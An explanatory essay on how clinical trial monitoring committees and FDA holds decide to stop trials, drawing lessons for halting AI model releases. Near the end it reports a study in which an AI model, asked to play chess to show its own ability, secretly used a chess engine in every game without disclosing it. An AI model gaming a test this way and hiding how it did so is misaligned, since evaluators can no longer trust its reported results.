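Someone has to check on patients during a trial, because the treatment may be killing them, or it may work so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. The doctors running the trial are badly placed to do this. FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001) warned that a doctor who knows the early trend might recruit different patients or monitor them differently. The final results would then partly reflect what the doctor expected.

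In 1967, an advisory group to the U.S. National Institutes of Health proposed giving the job to a formal committee that included outside experts.

Some evidence suggests that trials run better when only their committees see interim results. *Data Monitoring Committees*, a set of lecture slides by Fleming (2018), compares ten trials from each of two American cancer research networks. One network showed interim results only to its committees, and recruitment declined in none of its trials. The other shared them more widely, and recruitment declined in five. Fleming judged that two of that network's trials also ended early when they should have continued. Twenty trials is a small sample, and the networks may have differed in other ways.

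### Members, charter and meetings

The sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee, which can have as few as three members. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends doctors who specialise in the disease and a statistician who knows how to analyse unfinished trials. For unusually risky trials, it suggests adding a medical ethicist.

Apart from their fee, committee members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment, since they may not read the results objectively. A strict rule can exclude the people who know most about a disease, because they have often worked with the companies that develop drugs for it.

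The committee works under a written charter, drafted by either the sponsor or the committee and accepted by both. The charter sets out the criteria for stopping early, the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it can make, when it will meet, how many members must be present and who may see which data. The FDA wants the charter in place before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. If members wrote the rules after seeing the results, nobody could be sure that they hadn't chosen the rules to fit the results.

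An independent statistician prepares the interim analyses and presents them to the committee, but is not a member and has no vote. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, explains why the trial's own statistician should not do this. Suppose a trial is testing whether a drug improves heart failure, and another study reports that a similar drug helps patients live longer. The sponsor might want to make survival the main outcome. If the statistician advising on the change already knows that survival looks good in this trial, critics can say that the sponsor chose the new outcome because the results favored it. A separate statistician, however, may know the trial less well and explain it less clearly.

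Many committee meetings begin with an open session, which the sponsor and the trial's doctors can attend. This session covers matters that do not reveal which treatment is doing better, such as recruitment and late data. The sponsor and doctors then leave, and the committee discusses the comparative results with only the independent statistician present.

Most meetings end with a recommendation to continue. The report to the sponsor can be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed", which reveals almost nothing about the results. When the committee recommends a change, FDA advises it to include only the data the sponsor needs to decide, because the trial may still continue.

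### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. With a single analysis, a useless treatment therefore has a 5 percent chance of appearing to have an effect. Each additional analysis raises that chance.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments with the same 30 percent chance of success. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a difference that was significant at the 5 percent level. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant. Stopping at the earlier point would have led to a false report that one treatment was better.

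Five independent tests at the 5 percent significance level would have a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false positive. The risk grows more slowly with interim looks, to about 14 percent for five evenly spaced looks, because each look includes all the data from earlier ones. In a review of trials with harmful trends, DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) put the risk for five looks at nearly 19 percent, but this seems to be the figure for ten. McPherson calculated that ten looks raise the risk to nearly 20 percent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

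Early results can be very misleading when they rest on few events. Fleming describes an HIV trial in which 17 of 172 patients in one group had died by November 1993, compared with 2 of 168 in another. Both groups were taking the same treatment, zidovudine plus a placebo, so it could not explain the gap. Eighteen months later, 75 patients in the first group and 66 in the second had died. Fleming presumably chose this case because it is extreme, but a committee watching only those two groups would have found it hard to believe that the early gap was due to chance.

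### Stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary sets a higher standard of evidence for stopping early, to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent. Statisticians usually express the strength of the evidence as a *z* value, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (how much the difference would typically vary by chance). For a single test at the usual 5 percent level, the threshold is a *z* of 1.96.

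The best-known boundary is O'Brien-Fleming, which Fleming and Peter O'Brien published in 1979. For five evenly spaced looks, the *z* value needed at look *k* is

*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

To stop the trial at the first look, the committee needs a *z* of 4.56, which chance would produce about five times in a million. The required value then falls, and by the last look it is only slightly above 1.96. It remains above 1.96 because the committee has already looked four times.

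A simpler rule, associated with the statistician Richard Peto, requires a difference of three standard errors to stop at any interim look and roughly the usual significance level at the end. The Pocock boundary requires the same *z* value at every look, including the last.

| Look | Share of data | O'Brien-Fleming | Three-standard-error rule | Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 3.00 | 2.41 |
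| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | about 1.96 | 2.41 |

The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a treatment that finishes the trial with a *z* of 2.2 would fail under Pocock and pass under the other two. The deaths in the HIV example give a *z* of about 3.4, which would cross the three-standard-error line at any interim look but not the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the first look. A boundary limits how often false alarms occur, but they can still happen.

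These rules assume a fixed number of looks at the data at fixed points, which is inconvenient when patients join slowly or a committee needs an extra meeting. Alpha spending removes this restriction. Alpha is the total risk of a false positive that the trial allows, usually 5 percent. Before the trial starts, its statisticians choose a function that sets how much of this risk can be used by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, they calculate the stopping boundary from the share of the risk that has become available since the last look. The committee can then change the timing of its looks without changing the overall risk.

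A colon cancer trial in Fleming's slides shows how the boundary for stopping depends on when the committee reviews the data. Reviews were planned after every 125 deaths, up to 500, but the decisive one came after 301. The boundaries were p-values of 0.0015 at 250 deaths and 0.009 at 375, so the boundary at 301 fell between them, at 0.005. The result was 0.003, low enough to stop the trial. Longer follow-up supported the decision. Of the 304 patients on the combined drug treatment, 121 died, compared with 166 of the 315 who received no drugs.

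The choice of function can determine whether a trial stops. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots from the brains of stroke patients. Its investigators could stop at the first look, a quarter of the way through, if the probability was below 0.0125. It was 0.004, so they ended recruitment. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary with four looks would have required about 0.00001 at that point, so the trial would have continued. Reassuringly, the estimated benefit barely changed when the investigators added the patients who had joined in the meantime, though there were only 47 of them.

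### The tamoxifen trial

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial began in 1992 and tested whether tamoxifen, a drug doctors already used to treat breast cancer, could prevent the disease in women at increased risk. *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer* (1998), the trial's main report, states that 13,388 women took part.

Suppose, for illustration, that an early look at such a trial showed 70 breast cancers on placebo and 36 on tamoxifen. With groups of equal size and a drug that did nothing, each of the 106 cancers would be equally likely to occur in either group. The standard error of the difference would then be about √106, or 10.3, which gives

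*z* ≈ (70 − 36) / 10.3 ≈ 3.3.

A difference this large would not be enough to stop the trial at the first of five looks, even though chance would produce it in a single test only about once in a thousand times. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at that look is 4.56, and the cancers would have to split about 77 to 29 to cross it. At the second look, the boundary is 3.23, and this difference would just cross it.

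A committee may know that a drug appears to halve women's risk of cancer, but it cannot share this with the women taking a placebo. If the drug works, some of them will develop cancers that it could have prevented. But if the committee stops the trial too soon and the effect later shrinks, doctors may give healthy women the drug for years with little benefit.

The committee for the real trial also had to consider tamoxifen's side effects, which include blood clots and womb cancer. A drug that prevents one disease can still do more harm than good to people who were healthy when they started taking it. The committee therefore used separate rules for individual diseases and a combined index that weighed the benefits against known and possible harms. It also had to deal with unexpected eye problems in women on the drug.

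The committee was satisfied at the fourth interim analysis that tamoxifen prevented breast cancer and that the benefit outweighed the harm. Women on the drug had 45 percent fewer breast cancers. The researchers ended treatment in March 1998, 14 months early, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Tamoxifen*.

### Stopping for harm

Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of metoprolol for heart failure in which the committee needed an effect of 3.5 standard errors to stop early for benefit. To stop for harm, it needed 2.6 at first and 2.3 by the end. Doctors had long avoided this type of drug in heart failure because they feared it was dangerous. The drug reduced deaths, and the results crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through the trial.

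A committee should require strong proof before saying that a treatment works, but can act on weaker signs that it does not. If the committee wrongly stops a trial for harm, patients may lose a useful new drug, but they keep whatever treatment they had before. If it wrongly lets the trial continue, volunteers may die. A false claim of benefit can also put a useless or harmful drug into general use. The same trade-off between false stops and missed stops applies to releasing an AI model.

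Stopping a trial for harm by mistake can ruin a good treatment's reputation, and committees rarely get a second chance, as DeMets and colleagues point out. In a large trial of atenolol after heart attacks, an early look showed more deaths among patients on the drug, by about two standard errors. The committee let the trial continue, and with 16,000 patients, atenolol turned out to reduce deaths by 15 percent.

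Sometimes the harm is obvious early. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that many doctors already prescribed to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors assumed they saved lives. When less than a fifth of the expected deaths had occurred, 56 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 on placebo. The committee recommended a stop, the trial's leaders agreed, and the FDA immediately alerted doctors.

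Other committees have waited for stronger proof of harm. A small earlier trial had suggested that vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, cut deaths by more than half at a dose of 60 milligrams, and patients and doctors were enthusiastic. When a larger trial began to show extra deaths, its committee met more often but kept the trial going after a benefit had become very unlikely. The larger trial ended with 292 deaths at that dose and 242 on placebo. DeMets and colleagues say that the wait produced a more definitive result. But it also meant that patients kept taking a drug that was probably harming them.

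The boundaries are guidelines, and a committee can also stop a trial before the results cross one. In a trial of beta-carotene, which many people hoped would prevent lung cancer, smokers and asbestos workers who took it developed more lung cancers than those on placebo. The results had not met the criteria for stopping, but a Finnish trial had just found a similar increase. The committee recommended ending treatment, which stopped 21 months early. Ellenberg thinks that committees should otherwise apply the criteria they agreed to, and that a member who would not believe a result that crossed the boundary should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

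### Stopping for futility

A trial is futile if it is very unlikely to show a benefit even when run to the end. Stopping it saves money and spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work. Committees often judge futility by conditional power, which is the chance of a significant final result given the data so far. Ciolino and colleagues report that the cutoff for futility is typically between 10 and 20 percent.

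A committee's estimate of whether a trial will succeed depends heavily on what it assumes about the patients still to come. Suppose a trial was designed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the hoped-for effect, and the test statistic *z* is only 0.5 at the halfway point. If the current trend continues, the chance of success is about 4 percent. If the remaining patients benefit as much as the designers originally hoped, it is about 39 percent. Because the first assumption clearly favours stopping and the second favours continuing, the charter needs to specify which to use.

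A futility check increases the risk of abandoning a treatment that works, but not the risk of a false positive. A trial of intensive blood sugar control after strokes stopped for futility after recruiting 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21 percent of patients in each group had a good outcome. The rules allowed the committee to continue the trial after it crossed the futility boundary if other information justified doing so.

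### Whom a recommendation binds

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) states that, between the sponsor and the committee, "only the Sponsor has the capability to stop the study". A sponsor that rejects a committee's recommendation should justify and document the decision. If the committee recommended stopping, the agency strongly advises the sponsor to inform the regulators and the ethics committees that oversee the trial.

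EMA also describes what should happen when the committee and the trial's sponsor disagree. A committee considering recommending a stop should first consult outside experts, and the trial can pause recruitment in the meantime. If the sponsor's representatives then reject the recommendation, both sides should try to resolve the disagreement. The next step is a closed meeting between the committee, the experts and senior managers who have the power to decide but no part in the trial. EMA wants them to agree on a decision, because doctors who heard two opposing views might withdraw or change which patients they recruit.

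A trial committee normally communicates only with the sponsor, but if the two cannot agree, the committee may see no choice but to ask an ethics committee or regulator to stop the trial. This possibility gives the sponsor a reason to take the committee seriously.

American guidance gives the sponsor the same final say. FDA's 2024 draft would replace guidance from 2006, but the agency still listed it as not in effect in July 2026. The draft recommends that sponsors tell FDA about every recommendation related to safety. Existing regulations also require a sponsor to investigate whether the evidence behind a safety recommendation needs to be reported to FDA.

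The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, recently revised its guideline on good clinical practice. Under the new version, which has applied in the European Union since July 2025, a sponsor "may consider establishing" a committee to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. The sponsor therefore decides whether to have a committee and whether to follow its advice. If the sponsor sets one up, the members need relevant expertise and written procedures, and the sponsor must manage their conflicts of interest. U.S. regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials, in which doctors may treat patients who cannot give consent.

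Since these arrangements vary, a trial's protocol should make clear who decides. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols, asks researchers to name who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop.

### The clinical hold

A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. The sponsor cannot override it. Without such an order, FDA's comments on a trial are "solely advisory" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, 2010).

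A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends FDA an application. If FDA does not respond, the trial can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application. FDA can also impose a hold or allow the trial to begin sooner.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, the main one being an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. FDA can also impose a hold if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, if the company has given them misleading or incomplete information about the drug, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. It can put later and larger trials on hold if their design clearly cannot meet their stated aims.

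The rule on missing information puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA does not have to show a drug is dangerous if the company has not done the work needed to find out. An AI evaluator with the same power could hold a release for inadequate testing without having to prove the model unsafe.

FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. A full hold covers every trial under the application, while a partial hold lets some of the work continue. When FDA puts an ongoing trial on hold, investigators cannot give the drug to new patients. Patients already taking it normally have to stop, unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

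To get the hold lifted, the sponsor has to answer every problem FDA has identified. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), its internal manual, gives staff 14 days to tell the sponsor if the answer is incomplete. Once FDA has a complete answer, it has 30 days to lift, change or keep the hold. The trial cannot resume without FDA's permission even if the agency misses that deadline, so delay no longer favours the company as it did before the hold.

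The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides whether to impose or lift a hold and cannot delegate that decision to more junior staff. Reviewers make recommendations, and a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer must record the reasons. A sponsor that disputes the hold can ask FDA to reconsider through its ombudsman and its formal dispute process, but the trial stays on hold in the meantime.

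## How well have clinical trial committees used their power?

Committees have stopped some dangerous trials in time and rightly let several promising ones continue. The best-documented mistakes come from ending trials early because a treatment looked better than it was. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often sponsors reject a committee's advice.

In *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, a review of published trial reports, most of the trials that reported an interim analysis (444 of 586) continued as planned. Researchers stopped 53 early for benefit, 28 for futility, 22 for harm and 26 for other reasons.

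Stopping a trial for harm or futility resembles blocking an AI release, because fewer people then get the treatment or the model. But stopping a trial for benefit usually brings the treatment to more people sooner. If the benefit turns out not to be real, the mistake is more like releasing a model too early than wrongly blocking one.

### Do early stops exaggerate benefits?

A trial that stops early for benefit does so after a run of good results, some of which may be luck. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how much this affects the estimated benefit. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. The reviewers who judged whether trials were similar enough to compare did not know the results.

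The team compared relative risks. A relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so a lower number means a bigger benefit. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times the relative risk in the others. If a drug's relative risk was 0.8 in the other trials, a reduction of 20 percent, it would typically be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a reduction of 43 percent. On 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

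The gap was widest when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, meaning the deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes it was counting. A formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the team allowed for the number of events.

Several statisticians thought the comparison was biased. In a letter to the journal that published it, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected that the team had sorted trials by their results. Suppose twenty research groups run identical trials of a drug. By chance, some see better early results than others, and the luckiest cross the boundary for stopping early. The stopped trials will then look better than the rest even if every committee followed its rules. The remaining trials will slightly understate the benefit, because the luckiest are missing.

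In another letter, Goodman, Berry and Wittes recommended averaging all the trials on a question, including the stopped ones. Bassler's team had also compared the stopped trials with this wider average, and the ratio was 0.85 instead of 0.71. In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori argued that the best estimate was 0.71, 0.85 or something in between. They added that theory assumes an orderly world, whereas journals prefer striking results and an apparent success can discourage further trials.

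Other critics accepted that trials stopped early overstate the benefits of treatment, but questioned whether this was a reason to continue them. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney cited an oesophageal cancer trial that stopped recruiting after 90 patients. After three years, 30 percent of those who received the combined treatment were alive, compared with none of the comparison group. A larger trial would have measured the benefit more precisely, but more patients would have received the worse treatment.

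Liu and Garrison (2022) later settled part of the argument by simulating a million trials in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*. They set the true benefit themselves, so they could measure the error in each result exactly. In a typical small trial that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the apparent one. Large trials that stopped early exaggerated the reduction by only about 2 percentage points. The number of events mattered most, and trials needed about 250 to keep the error below 5 points.

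In simulations, fewer than 1 percent of treatments whose trials stopped early for apparent benefit were harmful. This is reassuring, but the result depends on assuming that only about one treatment in twenty is harmful.

Some of Bassler's original team have since moved closer to their critics' view. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, calculated that when stopped and completed trials are averaged together, stopping rules usually distort the result by less than 10 percent of the true benefit. But they warned that a stopped trial's own result can be quite misleading. Schou, Marschner and Askie, in *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses*, found that leaving out stopped trials makes a treatment look worse than it is.

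A reviewer who combines many trials can safely include those that stopped early, but a doctor who relies on one small stopped trial should expect a smaller benefit than it reported. Doctors have not always been so cautious. In 1999, researchers stopped a trial of bisoprolol, a beta-blocker, in patients having major surgery on their blood vessels. It had 112 patients and only 20 deaths and heart attacks, 18 of them in patients who did not receive the drug. I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* reports that guidelines began to recommend beta-blockers around surgery and hospitals adopted them as a measure of quality. In a later trial of more than 8,000 patients, which ran to completion, beta-blockers reduced heart attacks by 30 percent but doubled the risk of disabling strokes and increased deaths by about 30 percent.

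### Torcetrapib: a stop that protected patients

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol, and many people expected it to prevent heart attacks. Pfizer tested it in 15,067 high-risk patients. All took a statin, an established cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib.

In the last week of November 2006, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval of torcetrapib. Late that Friday, the trial's monitoring board reported that 82 patients on the drug had died, compared with 51 on the statin alone. Pfizer told the FDA the next afternoon that it was suspending the trial, according to Patient Care Online's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*. It also ended all its other trials of the drug and stopped developing it. Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006) put the cost of the halted trial at $800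 million.

The evidence that torcetrapib was harmful was strong, though not overwhelming. With groups of equal size, 82 deaths on the drug against 51 in the control group gives a *z* of about 2.7. A committee that required three standard errors for any early stop would have let the trial continue. But the difference would have crossed the metoprolol trial's boundary for harm, which was never higher than 2.6. The board also saw more heart problems and cancers among patients on torcetrapib, so it wasn't relying on the deaths alone.

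Frequent reviews also helped. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that only a month earlier, the board had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop the trial. Without the trial, the harm might have gone unnoticed for years. Doctors would at first have prescribed torcetrapib to patients who were already likely to have heart attacks, so a few extra deaths among them would not have looked suspicious.

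### AML12: a refusal to stop that proved right

The British trial AML12 tested whether patients with acute myeloid leukaemia lived longer after five courses of chemotherapy than after four. At two reviews in 1998, the fifth course appeared to cut the odds of death by 53 percent (p = 0.003) and then by 45 percent (p = 0.002).

The committee rightly doubted that one more course could help so much, so it let the trial continue. By the end, 157 patients assigned to five courses had died, compared with 140 assigned to four, according to *The mess that trials stopped early can leave behind* (Bastian, 2015). The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Stopping early could have led doctors to give future patients an extra round of toxic treatment without benefit.

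The trial's statistician and the committee's chair later described the case in *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003). They looked for a medical explanation, such as a change in the type of patient joining the trial, and found none. They concluded that the early benefit was probably due to chance and that committees should not stop at a fixed p-value. The committee had no formal stopping rule. The second result was slightly more than three standard errors from zero, so the three-standard-error rule would have allowed a stop, but the stricter O'Brien-Fleming boundary probably would not have.

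Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, describes two committees that let trials continue when early results suggested that the drug was saving lives. Halfway through a trial of tifacogin for severe sepsis, survival was 10 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo, but the difference later disappeared. In CHARM, a set of trials of a heart failure drug, a 24 percent reduction in deaths met the agreed criterion for stopping, but the reduction had shrunk to 9 percent by the end.

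These cases do not show how often committees are right to doubt a surprising result, because the magazine chose them to illustrate the dangers of stopping early. A committee that wrongly refused to stop a trial would also be less likely to publicise its decision. Doubt is riskier when the surprising result is a harm, so an evaluator who sees an AI model do something alarming and unexpected should be slower to dismiss it as a fluke.

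### Aducanumab: a disputed stop for futility

In March 2019, the drug company Biogen ended two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Six months later, Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong. In the larger dataset, patients on the high dose in one trial, EMERGE, had declined more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial, ENGAGE, had still failed.

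The prediction wrongly assumed both that the drug would work about equally well in the two trials and that its effect would not change much over time. EMERGE would have looked promising if Biogen had analysed it separately, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, a review of Alzheimer's drugs.

Even in EMERGE, the benefit was small. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.35 points for patients on the high dose.

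The early stop made this result harder to interpret. Only 1,812 of the 3,285 patients completed the two trials, and specialists inside the FDA disagreed about the remaining data. According to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, the agency's clinical reviewers called the effect in EMERGE "robust", while its statistical reviewers doubted that the trial was still adequate and well controlled. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against approval, and none voted for it. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. European and Japanese regulators refused to approve it.

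It is still unclear whether this was a false stop. If aducanumab doesn't help patients, Biogen reached the right result for a faulty reason. If the drug does help, stopping denied patients a clear answer. In both cases, Biogen followed a rule it had set in advance, and that rule was reliable only if its assumptions were correct. A company that sets a test score for halting a model's release also risks relying on wrong assumptions.

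### How often do sponsors reject the advice?

No reliable override rate exists. Committees advise in confidence, and a sponsor that goes against them has little reason to publicise it.

Applied Clinical Trials describes one case in which the investigators, rather than a drug company, rejected a committee's advice. In October 2003, the committee for a large trial of blood pressure drugs suggested that the trial might need to end early because more patients were dying on atenolol than on amlodipine. The investigators continued because they thought the gap might reflect differences in how well doctors were controlling blood pressure, and might close. In December 2004, mortality was 24 percent higher on atenolol, and they stopped the trial at once. One investigator who had wanted to continue later asked how anyone could defend that choice in court.

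A sponsor can also influence a recommendation before it becomes final, and even a complete count of rejected recommendations would miss such cases. Ellenberg describes how staff of the U.S. National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a public funder, behaved during the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials. They saw the interim results, refused to let the committee discuss its recommendations without them, and at times pressed it towards particular conclusions. According to a 2009 paper on the institute's procedures, when the institute was unhappy with a recommendation, it worked with the committee on a version it could accept. The institute has since allowed committees to meet without its staff.

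There is just as little evidence on trials stopped for commercial reasons. Of the 586 trials with interim analyses, 4 percent stopped for reasons other than benefit, harm or futility, and some of those reasons may have been commercial. The true share could be higher, since a company that drops a trial to save money may never publish it.

Companies may also welcome an early stop for benefit because it gets a drug to the regulator faster. Victor Montori, one of Bassler's co-authors, told I.M. Matters that speed can become the objective at the expense of complete information. Goodman replied that sponsors are much less able to interfere with monitoring than with publication. Bassler and colleagues' data give Goodman some support. Among trials that named their funder, companies funded 53 percent of those that stopped early and 56 percent of those that did not. If commercial pressure were a major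 cause of early stops, companies would probably have funded a larger share of the stopped trials.

### The AstraZeneca dispute

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in a large trial, mostly in the United States. The trial's monitoring committee had seen more recent data. It told the company and the U.S. National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which was supporting the trial, that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. The institute published a statement about the committee's concern early the next morning.

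AstraZeneca said its figure came from a planned interim analysis with a cutoff in mid-February. Later that week, it published an updated figure of 76 percent. The difference was small, and the vaccine still worked well, but the dispute damaged confidence in the company's announcements.

The case shows where a committee can get leverage when it objects to a sponsor's conduct, although this committee was not trying to stop anything and the company had not rejected a recommendation about the trial. The committee could complain to a public body that was willing to publish. But members of a committee for a purely commercial trial have usually signed confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the trial. Fleming and colleagues, who wrote up an expert panel's advice on committees in 2017, asked what such members could do if a sponsor misled the public, and raised the possibility of a mediation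 process.

### Weak points in the committees

The panel's advice reflects the experience of people who had served on hundreds of trials. Many of them also had links to drug companies. They described several ways a sponsor can weaken a committee without rejecting its advice.

Fleming and colleagues accepted that sponsors choose and pay committee members, but suggested that a trial's academic leaders could choose them instead and its data centre could pay them. Ellenberg proposed letting the FDA review the members and reject those with conflicts of interest. She cites the trials of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it harmed the heart. The chair of one committee turned out to have significant financial ties to the manufacturer. Nobody can establish whether those ties affected his judgement, but they gave people reason to doubt it.

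Many companies give committee members the same contracts they give consultants who help develop products. Some contracts require members to cover the sponsor's legal costs, or protect members only if they use the sponsor's lawyers. A lawyer whose main duty is to defend the company may not be the best person to defend a member who warned it about a dangerous drug. In U.S. government trials, federal law bars the government from indemnifying committee members who are not its employees.

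Lawsuits against committee members have been rare, but several members have had to defend themselves or give evidence. In principle, patients could sue a member for stopping a trial too late, or investors could sue for stopping one too soon. Most of the panel thought legal protection would help members concentrate on the patients, but a few worried it would make members reckless.

A committee's written charter can also make its work harder. Some charters limit the number of meetings or let members see only safety data. Without data on a drug's benefits, members can't easily judge whether a side effect is acceptable, as it may be if the drug saves lives. Other charters have the groups labeled only "A" and "B", so members don't know which received the drug. The panel thought this could endanger patients.

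Reports to committees range from a dozen tables to thousands of pages, and committees can miss a warning sign in a very long one. If the committee wants another analysis, its statistician may have to ask the sponsor for data or permission, and the request can reveal to the sponsor that something looks wrong.

Inexperience makes these problems worse. In an unpublished survey that Fleming and colleagues cite, only 8 percent of committee members said they had received training for the work, and nearly all thought it would have helped. The panel suggested placing a newcomer on each committee alongside an experienced member, but few trials had tried this.

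### Why sponsors usually comply

Much of a committee's advice is easy for sponsors to accept. A recommendation to continue changes nothing, stopping for futility saves money, and stopping for benefit can bring earlier approval and some prestige. In Bassler and colleagues' sample, 68 percent of the stopped trials appeared in five leading medical journals, compared with 30 percent of the others. A high rate of agreement would therefore be weak evidence of a committee's power. A better test is whether sponsors comply when a committee recommends stopping a trial of a valuable product because of harm.

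A drug company has a lot to lose by refusing a committee's recommendation to stop a trial. It normally runs a large trial to persuade regulators to approve the drug, and they will eventually see the deaths. If Pfizer had continued with torcetrapib, it would probably have been paying for more evidence against its own product. Regulators and ethics committees can also intervene, and if patients die after the company rejects a warning, their families may sue.

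Rejecting the committee's advice can also damage the trial's credibility. To argue against the advice, managers have to look at results that the trial was designed to keep from them. Regulators and journal editors may then suspect that this knowledge influenced every later decision, and they might not trust a favourable result.

Some trials' own rules require justification for a rejection, as in the protocol for a recent antibiotics trial (*Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy*).

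AI companies face few of these pressures. They can usually sell a model without a regulator's approval, and their executives can see the test results before the evaluators make a recommendation. A purely advisory evaluator at an AI company would therefore probably be overruled more often than a trial committee is.

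## Can safety tests show when a release should be stopped?

Safety tests can give strong evidence for stopping a release when the model fails often, or when a single failure is serious enough. They are much worse at showing that a release is safe. A few hundred runs without a failure can't rule out a fault that would cause thousands of failures once millions of people use the model.

It is harder to draw conclusions from AI safety tests than from clinical trials. Patients in a trial roughly resemble the people who would later take the drug, and outcomes such as death are clear. AI evaluators invent the situations they test, which may not resemble real use, and two careful people can disagree about whether a model has failed.

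### From a score to a crossed threshold

Under frameworks like OpenAI's, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, and the company can release the model once it judges those safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows this order, first reporting separate tests for the High and Critical thresholds in biology and then covering safeguards.

Google also uses a warning level below its critical threshold. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed this level for cyberattacks and that a revised version might reach the critical threshold within months. In response, it sped up its work on safeguards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold and whether the model had crossed it. They want independent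 bodies to help set thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertain results.

A model that scores low on a test may still have crossed a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

High scores can be ambiguous too. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a measure of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. The first result could count as cheating or as a fair reading of a vague instruction, but Astra's failure to disclose the engine is troubling either way.

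Evaluators have to interpret tests of safeguards as well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9 percent per attempt. If attempts were independent, a persistent attacker would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding within about 24 tries. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much the model's answer would help the attacker and how quickly OpenAI would notice and block them.

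### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the evaluator can be fairly confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. But a 1 percent failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs can't establish that.

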